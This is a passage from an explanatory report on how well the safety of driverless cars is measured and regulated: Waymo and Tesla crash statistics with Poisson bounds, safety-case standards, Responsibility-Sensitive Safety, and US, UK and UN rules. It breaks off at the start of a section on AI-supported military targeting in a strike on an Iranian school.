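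The San Francisco result is the hardest to reconcile with Waymo's page, which gives a 90% reduction there. IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's figure covers injuries. The benchmark may also matter more in San Francisco than elsewhere. Waymo's benchmark injury rate for human drivers is more than three times as high there as in Phoenix, partly because of the city's dense streets, so the choice of streets to compare could change the result considerably.

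The method behind Waymo's page has also passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano et al., 2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles and uses the same location weighting. Kusano and colleagues also checked their methods against a published list of good practice for such studies. Kusano oversees safety data research at Waymo, and the outside reviewers assessed the company's method but did not collect the data. The paper and the IIHS study are separate analyses of largely the same driving, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the counting is sound than of how the cars will perform in the future.

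### How much could be luck?

Crashes with serious injuries are rare enough for chance to affect the comparison with human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) reproduces Waymo's figures through March 2026, which cover about 220 million miles. They show 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than expected for human drivers, a difference of 47. If 47 is 94% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had about three.

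The Poisson distribution describes how often rare, independent events occur when their long-run average is known. If the average is λ, the probability of seeing exactly *k* events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. To find the range of averages that fit a count of three, we look for the two values at which three would be a surprise:

- If the true average were 0.6, three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time.
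- If it were 8.8, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. That is 1% to 18% of the 50 crashes expected at the human rate, a reduction of roughly 82% to 99%. This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact. The benchmark is an estimate, but it draws on billions of miles of driving, so chance adds little uncertainty. Bias in the benchmark is a larger worry. Even at the upper end of the interval, the benchmark would have to overstate the human rate about sixfold for the reduction to disappear.

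In the IIHS study, driverless cars had 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200. The same method gives a reduction of 59% to 75%. The interval is narrow because 64 is a much larger count than three.

Waymo's count of serious crashes has barely risen as its cars have driven more miles. At the end of 2025, Waymo reported a 92% reduction, or 35 fewer crashes than expected of human drivers, which implies that about three occurred. The June 2026 total is also about three, so Waymo's cars apparently had no serious crashes in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have been expected to have 20 over the same distance of about 100 million miles. The count may still rise, because Waymo relies on police reports to grade injuries and marks a case "unknown" when it has not obtained the report in time. Five more serious crashes would bring the June total to eight, against 58 expected,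 which would still be an 86% reduction.

### What the record can show about deaths

By October 2026, three fatal crashes had involved Waymo cars, and the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The first, in San Francisco in January 2025, involved several vehicles, including an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and landing in the road. In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a man who had walked into the street and knocked him into the path of a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to a preliminary police account reported in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. Waymo said its car had slowed to about 5 mph and that the man struck its left rear.

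If driverless cars have a true death rate of *r* per mile, the probability that they drive *n* miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles with no deaths, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a fleet does no worse would take 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of *k* deaths is roughly 1.96/√*k*. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

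Waymo has driven about as far as the first of those figures, but it hasn't passed the test, because there have been deaths. Human drivers at the 2016 national rate would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had two fatal crashes over that distance, excluding the Dallas crash, which happened later and in a city outside the count. The Poisson interval for two events runs from 0.2 to 7.2, which is consistent with a death rate anywhere from a twelfth of the human rate to more than twice as high.

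If we count only deaths for which the car was responsible, Waymo's total is zero on present accounts, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. But the human rate would also have to exclude deaths that other people caused, which would push it below 1.09, so a bound of 1.1 would not show that Waymo is safer than human drivers.

The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it includes freeways and rural roads and is based on deaths, while Waymo's record is based on fatal crashes. If we use it anyway, Waymo, with three fatal crashes on record, would need to reach about 800 million miles without another to show a lower rate with the same confidence. At the spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, that would take until early 2029, though the fleet is growing.

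Waymo agrees that its cars haven't driven enough miles for it to report deaths separately. It points instead to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make a lower death rate plausible, but they depend on how accurately the simulation reproduces the road. They also cover only crashes that human drivers caused, and driverless cars could kill people in ways that human drivers don't.

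### How far to trust the comparison

Waymo runs the analysis and has a commercial interest in the result. However, the law requires the crash reports it uses, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan quoted by CleanTechnica, thinks the consistency of the results across cities supports them. Outsiders still depend on Waymo for the number of miles driven, and IIHS used the same source, so its study would not have detected an error in the mileage. The Los Angeles Times also reports that sceptics worry companies have a reason to underreport crashes or classify them as milder than they were.

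Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) looked at individual crashes instead of rates. It used Waymo's federal reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless car and in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In another 12, a vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from some other direction, and in 12 more, somebody ran into a moving one. Waymo wrote these reports, but its cars' cameras record what happened, and a false account would risk a federal investigation.

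Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, draws a less favorable conclusion from similar data. In a letter described by The Verge Today (2026), it told a Senate committee that about 80% of Waymo's crashes were rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally. Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would, but the share is high because they have avoided nearly all the other kinds. The high share still suggests where the cars could improve, for example by braking more predictably.

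The group also objected that 45% of the crashes involved a Waymo with no passengers, so nobody in the car could be hurt and there was often nothing to set off the passenger airbags. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that it counts injuries to people outside the car. Empty cars must still lower the injury count somewhat. The pedestrian figures, which show a 93% reduction, are better evidence because an empty car is as dangerous to a person on foot as an occupied one.

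Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which another party makes contact with its car, so it leaves out some crashes that its cars may contribute to. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto US 101 in San Francisco by mistake and stopped in a lane, according to Understanding AI, which cites Waymo's crash report. An SUV steering around it collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes this crash because nobody touched the Waymo. Police data on human drivers also leave out such crashes, but a car that tends to stop in awkward places may cause more of them than a person does.

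The average driver is also an easy benchmark to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Waymo says it chose that benchmark to measure the effect on roads as they are. It would also like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. CleanTechnica suggested a comparison with new cars that have modern driver assistance, and Waymo's work with the insurer Swiss Re comes closest to that. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap, although Waymo took part in that research too.

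Waymo's totals combine years of different software. The company says that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part to give reliable results. Waymo's count of avoided injury crashes rose from 544 at the end of 2025 to 841 in June 2026, while the expected number of injury crashes rose by about 360. By this rough check, the reduction in the first half of 2026 alone was about 82%, the same as in the whole record. A fault in a single release could still go unnoticed in these totals, as the school bus violations did because they injured no one.

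The result may not hold in other weather or on other roads. The five cities have almost no snow, so neither Waymo's record nor the benchmark includes it. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that the vehicles are probably much safer than people in most driving conditions, but only within the places where companies allow them to operate. Human crash rates rise late at night, but the benchmark can't be adjusted for the time of day because the states publish mileage only as annual averages.

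Rare disasters are the biggest gap in the evidence. Suppose a software fault caused one catastrophe per billion miles, and each killed 20 people. That fault alone would add two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly double the human rate. The probability of driving 271.3 million miles without seeing it is e^(−0.27), or 76%, so we'd expect a long and excellent record before the first disaster. The Poisson calculation also assumes that crashes are independent, which may not hold for a fleet running identical software, because an update or an unusual event can affect many cars on one day. Mileage cannot rule out such faults, so a developer has to look for them in other ways before it releases the software.

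### Tesla and the other operators

Two sets of figures on the safety of Tesla's robotaxis conflict, and neither is a sound comparison with human drivers. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with a human monitor in each car. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its count from the federal reports. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles, or one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla says an American driver has a minor collision every 229,000 miles, while an NHTSA estimate is one crash every 500,000 miles. Fortune concluded that the robotaxis were crashing four or eight times as often as human drivers, depending on which of these rates is used.

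That conclusion comes from comparing crashes that companies must report, including small bumps, with those that human drivers choose to report. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), summarising the news site Electrek, gives a median speed before the crash of 1 mph across 43 Tesla robotaxi reports, with a maximum of 29 mph. Many of these crashes would never appear in a police file. But the cars in the early count had monitors on board who could have prevented some crashes, so the software might have crashed more often without them.

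In October 2026 Tesla published its own safety report, covering 3.1 million miles driven with no employee in the car between 22 January and 18 October. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), Tesla counted no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimated that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury collisions, 4.1 airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists.

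The pedestrian figure is almost no evidence of safety, because human drivers would also have a clean record over that distance about 60% of the time. The injury figure, zero where 9.1 were expected, would by the rule of three imply a rate at least two-thirds lower than the human one, but Tesla counts only injury collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla mentions a crash that this rule excludes, in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and an occupant ended up in hospital. Waymo would have counted that crash. Tesla's rule would have removed at least 72 of the 78 Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined. Unless Tesla filtered its human benchmark in the same way, the zero and the 9.1 are not comparable.

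Tesla marks some of its crash descriptions as confidential business information, so outsiders can't easily check what happened. It did so for four crashes in September 2026 involving its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, with a test driver on board and driver assistance switched on. UA.News reports that people suffered minor injuries in two of them.

Even less is known about the rest of the industry. IIHS attributed 50 of the police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 to Cruise and 10 to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, but had no mileage for either. Zoox had reported 18 crashes in California in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times, but without its mileage we can't tell whether that is a good or poor record. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the newspaper that the best automated systems now have fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody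 can yet say the same of the industry as a whole.

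## How does a developer show that a driverless car is safe enough to release?

A developer has to judge whether a driverless car is safe enough before the car has driven much on its own, and even a long driving record can miss a rare disaster. Developers therefore gather evidence in advance. They define where the car may drive, work out what could go wrong there, test the car, write up the results as a safety case and decide whether to release it. After release they watch for signs that they were wrong. Standards bodies have published detailed guidance for this work, but US federal law doesn't require a developer to convince anyone outside the company that its cars are safe before they go into service.

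### Where the car may drive and what could go wrong

The developer starts by defining the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. It might cover all surface streets in Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in dense fog or on flooded roads. The domain determines which hazards engineers must analyse and which tests are relevant. The car must also be able to stay inside the domain. Waymo, for example, found that its cars might slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water.

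The engineers then list hazards. The oldest of the main standards, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a sensor losing power or a memory error corrupting a steering command. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily a driver could keep control. Together the ratings determine how rigorous the design and testing must be, on a scale from A to D, the strictest. Many hazards move up the scale in a driverless car because there is no driver to correct the fault.

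ISO 26262 would not have caught the main problems in the Uber and Cruise crashes, because no part had failed. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken but the system can't handle the situation. Low sun may dazzle a working camera, or a planner may be designed, as Uber's was, on the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger such harm, then improve the system or keep the car from driving in those conditions.

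Machine learning makes both kinds of analysis harder, because no line of code in a neural network corresponds to "detect pedestrians". The network's behaviour depends on the examples it was trained on. Inspecting the hardware would not reveal, for instance, that a detector had been trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two older standards to machine learning. Developers have to specify what the training data must cover, look for gaps in it, test the model on separate data and keep checking its performance after release.

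ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole automated driving system, including its design, verification and validation. Verification checks that engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks that a car built to that specification drives safely. Cruise's car could have passed verification, because its software was supposed to pull over after a side impact. The letters PAS and TS mark documents on which ISO has reached less consensus than a full standard requires.

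UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, is a standard for safety cases. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who reconstructed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard lists many topics that the developer must either address or give a reason for leaving out, and it requires an independent assessor to check the result. It sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. The lists help a team catch hazards it has forgotten, but they can't cover hazards that nobody has thought of.

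### Testing by scenario

Developers test in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. A simulator can run a dangerous situation a million times without hurting anyone, but its results are only as accurate as its models of sensors, tyres and people. Track tests use the real car with dummies and staged traffic, but they cover far fewer situations. Tests on public roads, usually with a trained driver on board at first, show how the car responds to real road users, though dangerous events there are rare.

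Scenario-based testing combines the three. Engineers describe a situation, such as another car cutting in sharply, using numbers for both cars' speeds, the gap between them and the grip of the road. They then vary the numbers and record how often the driverless car crashes. If a sharp cut-in happens once every 1,000 miles, and the software crashes in two of a million simulated cut-ins, that scenario would add two crashes per billion miles. The simulations include as many sharp cut-ins as a billion miles of driving, which no developer could complete before release.

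Adding up every scenario in the same way gives an estimate of the overall crash rate:

crash rate = sum over all scenarios of (how often the scenario occurs × the probability of a crash when it does)

A scenario with six variables and ten values for each has a million versions, and one with ten variables has ten billion. Engineers therefore test only a sample, concentrating on the versions where the outcome changes from a near miss to a crash.

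The sum can include only scenarios that somebody has listed. ISO 21448 therefore separates known scenarios from unknown ones, and a developer needs confidence that the unknown ones will not push the total risk over the limit. For this reason, *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on how to structure safety arguments for automated vehicles, pairs scenario tests with a "global" criterion, which uses statistics from the car's actual operation regardless of scenario. These statistics can show that something is missing from the list, though usually only after the car has encountered it.

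A statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, gives a rough estimate of how often cars will meet kinds of situations that testing missed. The share of future encounters that will be of a new kind is about equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If test cars have logged 20,000 unusual encounters, one per 1,000 miles, and 300 kinds have appeared only once, then about 1.5% of the next unusual encounters will be of a kind not yet logged, or one every 67,000 miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles in a quarter would initially meet new kinds at a rate of about 750 a quarter. Most would be harmless, but the method does not estimate how many. It also assumes that the surroundings stay the same, so its estimate would be too low for a new city.

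A developer can also underestimate a situation it knows about. Koopman thinks systems that learn the whole driving task from data will struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. For example, a stop sign on the side of a school bus, or in a crossing guard's hand, means something different from one on a post. He recommends putting extra effort into school buses early in the design, partly because failure with them would be a warning that the system may also fail on other rare rules.

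### A formula for following distance

For some hazards, developers can replace a very large number of tests with a rule and a proof. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rules define safe distances and proper responses to danger. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if every car in traffic followed them.

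The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The following car keeps accelerating through its whole response time, then brakes more gently than the car ahead. The smallest safe gap is the distance the following car needs to stop, minus the distance the car ahead needs:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

Here v is the speed of the following car, u the speed of the car ahead, ρ the response time, a the following car's greatest acceleration during that time, b the least braking it will achieve, and B the hardest braking expected of the car ahead. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

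In one example, two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of 2 m/s². The following car brakes at 4 m/s² and the car ahead at 8 m/s².

- While it responds, the following car covers 15 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 7.75 metres and speeds up to 16 m/s.
- It then needs 16² / (2 × 4) = 32 metres to stop.
- The car ahead stops within 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.06 metres.
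- The gap must be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.06 = 25.7 metres, or about 1.7 seconds of driving.

The safe following distance depends heavily on the braking assumptions. If the following car could also reliably brake at 8 m/s², 9.7 metres would be enough. A cautious developer would choose a larger gap, but other drivers tend to cut into large gaps.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions between cars travelling in the same line. The proof used KeYmaera X, a program for reasoning about systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion. The paper also translates the model into Python in a way that ensures the safety result still holds for the code. The proof is much stronger than a test result because it covers every combination of speeds and distances that the model allows.

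But the formula assumes that the measured positions and speeds of both cars are correct. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 12 m/s but the perception software measures 15. The safe gap is 30.8 metres, but the formula gives 25.7, so the car can obey the rule and still be about five metres too close. The rule also doesn't cover objects that the software fails to detect. RSS would not have saved the woman in Tempe without better perception, because Uber's software had located her in a lane she was not in or classed her as stationary. Researchers have worked on versions that allow for uncertain perception, including PURSS, which *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) cites.

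The braking figures are assumptions too. If the car ahead hits a stationary truck and stops almost instantly, the safe gap grows by that car's 14 metres of stopping distance, to nearly 40 metres. On ice, the following car might not be able to brake at 4 m/s². A safety case that relies on RSS therefore needs separate evidence for the car's perception and for the assumed braking figures.

### Assembling the safety case

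The safety case then connects all this work to a single top claim. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) takes the "absence of unreasonable risk" as the top-level goal. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo then divides the problem into the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Each of these three layers has its own hazards and acceptance criteria, the limits the system must meet.

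Waymo has published the method but not the complete safety case. The top of a case built this way, for a release in one city, could look like this illustrative example.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cars pose no unreasonable risk when they drive without a human in the stated domain | Every identified hazard belongs to one of three layers, and the cars meet the criteria for each layer | The three claims below |
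| Architecture: faults in the vehicle, sensors and computers rarely lead to harm | Dangerous faults are very unlikely, or the car detects them and stops safely | Fault analysis under ISO 26262; tests in which engineers disable parts on purpose |
| Behaviour: the cars avoid crashes and obey traffic law | Collisions and violations stay below set limits in known scenarios and on the road | Simulations, track tests, supervised miles |
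| Service: staff handle what the software cannot | Remote assistance answers correctly and in time | Logs of past requests, drills with the emergency services |

There would be narrower claims under "behaviour", such as that the cars stay stopped for a school bus while its signals are on. Bus cameras in Austin showed that this claim was false. In a properly maintained case, the company can then no longer claim that the cars obey traffic law, so it can't claim that they pose no unreasonable risk on streets with school buses. It has to exclude those streets at those hours or produce convincing evidence of a fix. The January 2026 incident also undermines a claim in the last row, because the remote agent gave the wrong answer.

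A company can too easily be persuaded by its own safety case, because it chooses the claims, runs the tests and has a launch date, and people who set out to support a conclusion usually find support for it. Waymo's method includes a check, called a Case Credibility Assessment, on whether the arguments are reasonable and the evidence trustworthy. Waymo (2025) also reported that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. An audit of a programme mainly shows that the company follows a sound process, which is weaker evidence than an outsider repeating the tests. The audit did not prevent the school bus violations, which Austin was documenting in the same month.

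### How safe is safe enough?

The top claim needs a clear standard of risk. A simple one is that the cars must be safer than the average human driver. Developers can test this against crash data, as Waymo does, but bad drivers raise the average crash rate and make it easy to beat. Suppose careful people have one crash per million miles and do 90% of the driving, while impaired or distracted people have five and do the remaining 10%. The average is 1.4. A robotaxi that crashes 25% less often than average has 1.05 crashes per million miles, slightly more than the careful drivers. It would still reduce crashes overall if it replaced a cross-section of drivers, but a careful person who switched to it would be a little less safe.

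Britain chose a stricter comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, reports that the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had offered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or better than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that they disagreed. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a more ambitious one.

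Nobody has crash statistics for careful and competent drivers, so the government's ten draft principles describe behaviour instead. They include anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, taking particular care around vulnerable road users and responding to instructions from the emergency services. People in the government's research workshops also found it easier to describe good driving by behaviour than by outcomes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping, using as its human reference a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

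The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. British trials will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results for some years, local police data are unreliable in places, and collision counts come too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. These are good reasons not to make a number the only test, but a regulator could still set one to apply once a fleet has driven far enough.

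Engineers and international regulators mostly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This definition covers every kind of hazard, including those with no equivalent in human driving, such as a bad software update that reaches the whole fleet overnight, but it doesn't specify who decides what is reasonable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) found that a UN rule on automated lane-keeping and the European Union's rule on automated driving both use this definition and take human driving performance as the baseline for acceptable risk. The review also found it unclear how regulators are to deal in practice with anything beyond net accident statistics. A safety claim therefore depends mostly on the developer's acceptance criteria, and an outsider who cannot see them cannot judge the claim.

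### After release

Waymo described its release process in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It reviews a release against a set of metrics before approving it, then monitors whether the cars meet those metrics on the road. Deciding what to do when they don't is harder. Waymo refused to suspend its Austin service at school bus times, but Koopman lists alternatives, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using online bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

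Koopman's broader objection is that a good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving. A human driver who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, even with a clean crash record. He suggests a points system for driverless fleets, like the one for human drivers, under which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to suspend operations or stop driving in the conditions where they occurred. He also wants people outside the company to help set the criteria for suspension.

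Waymo argued in Austin that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses. A reader who commented on Koopman's article argued more generally that most people commit ten or more moving violations a day, so if driverless cars greatly reduce deaths and injuries, a weakness in a few rare situations may be acceptable. This is a strong argument against grounding a whole fleet, but a much weaker one against a narrow restriction. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoid about three injury crashes per million miles compared with average drivers. If a pause at school bus times had taken away 100,000 miles of Waymo driving, and average human drivers had covered them instead, the expected result would have been about 0.3 extra injury crashes. That harm is real, but small enough to accept in order to remove a known danger to children while engineers worked on the fault. Waymo's method also counts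 compliance with driving rules among its possible acceptance criteria, so a low crash rate alone should not satisfy it.

California has come closest to Koopman's proposal. In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars entered closed ramps and construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over the same problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. When the cars returned to freeways and did it again, the state banned them from those roads in November, calling the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The cars may still use ordinary streets, so the ban covers only the roads where the problem occurred. Waymo also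 has to prove the repair to the state before its cars return to freeways, which the federal recall did not require.

### What American law requires

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The federal government does not approve vehicles before sale, and NHTSA checks them afterwards. The standards cover features such as brakes, lights and mirrors, but do not include a test of how well software drives. A car with a steering wheel and pedals can therefore meet every federal standard and go into service as a robotaxi with untested driving software, unless a state such as California requires a permit.

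The standards are a direct obstacle for a car without those controls, such as Tesla's Cybercab. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 after certifying that they met all applicable standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of an estimated 1,000 vehicles to examine the basis for that certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One standard requires a foot control for the service brakes, and the Cybercab has no brake pedal.

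*Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (Primary Ignition, 2026) reports that NHTSA then ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million. The agency asked, among other things, whether Tesla had relied on temporary pedals and steering wheels to certify the cars. Tesla replied, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, had instead applied for an exemption in August 2025. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHTSA approved it in July 2026.

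Federal rules are changing, mostly to accommodate driverless cars. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for fully automated cars. Primary Ignition expects no final rule before 2028. In October NHTSA proposed to remove some requirements for manual lighting controls and to standardise optional cyan lamps that mark a car as automated, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Neither proposal would require a driving test. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was also developing requirements for how automated cars behave on the road. NHTSA plans objective, repeatable tests of particular driving skills, but it listed that work as being at a stage before any proposed rule.

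Koopman has asked for federal tests of this kind, covering school buses, stop signs, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. He accepts that a road test cannot prove a car safe, but it would keep clearly incapable cars off the road and give regulators a firmer basis for a recall if a car passed the test and later failed in traffic.

Congress has considered making safety cases compulsory. A House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. According to Smart Cities Dive, the January draft would require manufacturers to submit a safety case to NHTSA but let them certify it themselves. It would also stop states from regulating vehicles with a case on file, except perhaps those already in use. In testimony to the House committee, Brooks (2026) objected that the draft would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".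 The objection is serious. A safety case is useful because sceptics can challenge it, and a sceptic might never see one that is filed without review.

Driverless trucks have attracted more agreement. In May 2026 another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for them, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The manufacturer would have to show through a safety case that the truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The case would have to include the operational design domain, a hazard analysis, a cybersecurity plan and evidence that the truck can recognise school buses, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The manufacturer would still certify the result itself.

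### Britain and the United Nations

In Britain, the government makes this decision. Under the 2024 Act, the authorities first check that a vehicle meets technical standards, a step called type approval. The transport secretary then decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally, with particular regard to the safety principles. The secretary must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles are performing, and the Act provides for sanctions and independent investigations. The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026, and the government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation. One draft principle requires any comparison with human drivers to reflect similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's American mileage would therefore be weaker evidence of safety in London than in Phoenix.

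On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully automated driving. It adopted two because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheelers, and the British government expects it to take effect in early 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country has to write it into national law before it becomes binding there.

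Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a record of the negotiations, the global regulation requires simulation, track and real-world tests, and a safety case showing that the system can do the whole driving task. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the regulation sets no single performance threshold. The draft of Regulation No. 185 did set a general standard of being at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and it also required showing the absence of unreasonable risk.

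This approach can handle very different vehicles, but the result depends on the skill of the authority that reads the safety case. Under Regulation No. 185, an approval authority can reject a weak safety case. In the United States, manufacturers would probably keep judging their own safety cases unless Congress changed the system. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the American delegate said her government intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. China's delegate said China was preparing a national rule based on the same draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

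## How can an AI-supported targeting process strike the wrong place?

A driverless car scans the street many times a second, so it has repeated chances to correct a mistake, but a cruise missile aimed at a building flies to the coordinates planners gave it. If the building's use has changed since analysts last described it, somebody has to notice before the launch. An American analyst noticed that the building in Minab had changed, but the information never reached anyone who could stop the strike.

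### From database entry to strike

For fixed targets such as bases, the American process starts long before a war, when analysts record what each site is. The official database for these records, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. It also holds the no-strike lists of protected sites. *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that a congressional watchdog judged MIDB "unable to meet current needs" in 2020. Its partly automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

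Before an operation, planners nominate and rank targets. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists and military lawyers review the list, and a commander approves it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers also check the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the operation. If something looks odd, they should have image-analysis software compare old and new satellite pictures. Commanders can also order target vetting, in which officials review the intelligence again, including any disagreement about what the site is. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable".

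Most of these people rely on the record for the site's identity. A lawyer judges whether a naval facility is a lawful target, and a weapons planner works out which missile would destroy it. Both can do their jobs well without checking whether the site is still a naval facility.

### What Maven and Claude do

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme that used computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 inputs, including these detections, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. It suggests targets, recommends weapons and helps set priorities, and staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Bloomberg's main account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports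 that preparing target lists took staff hours in past conflicts. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

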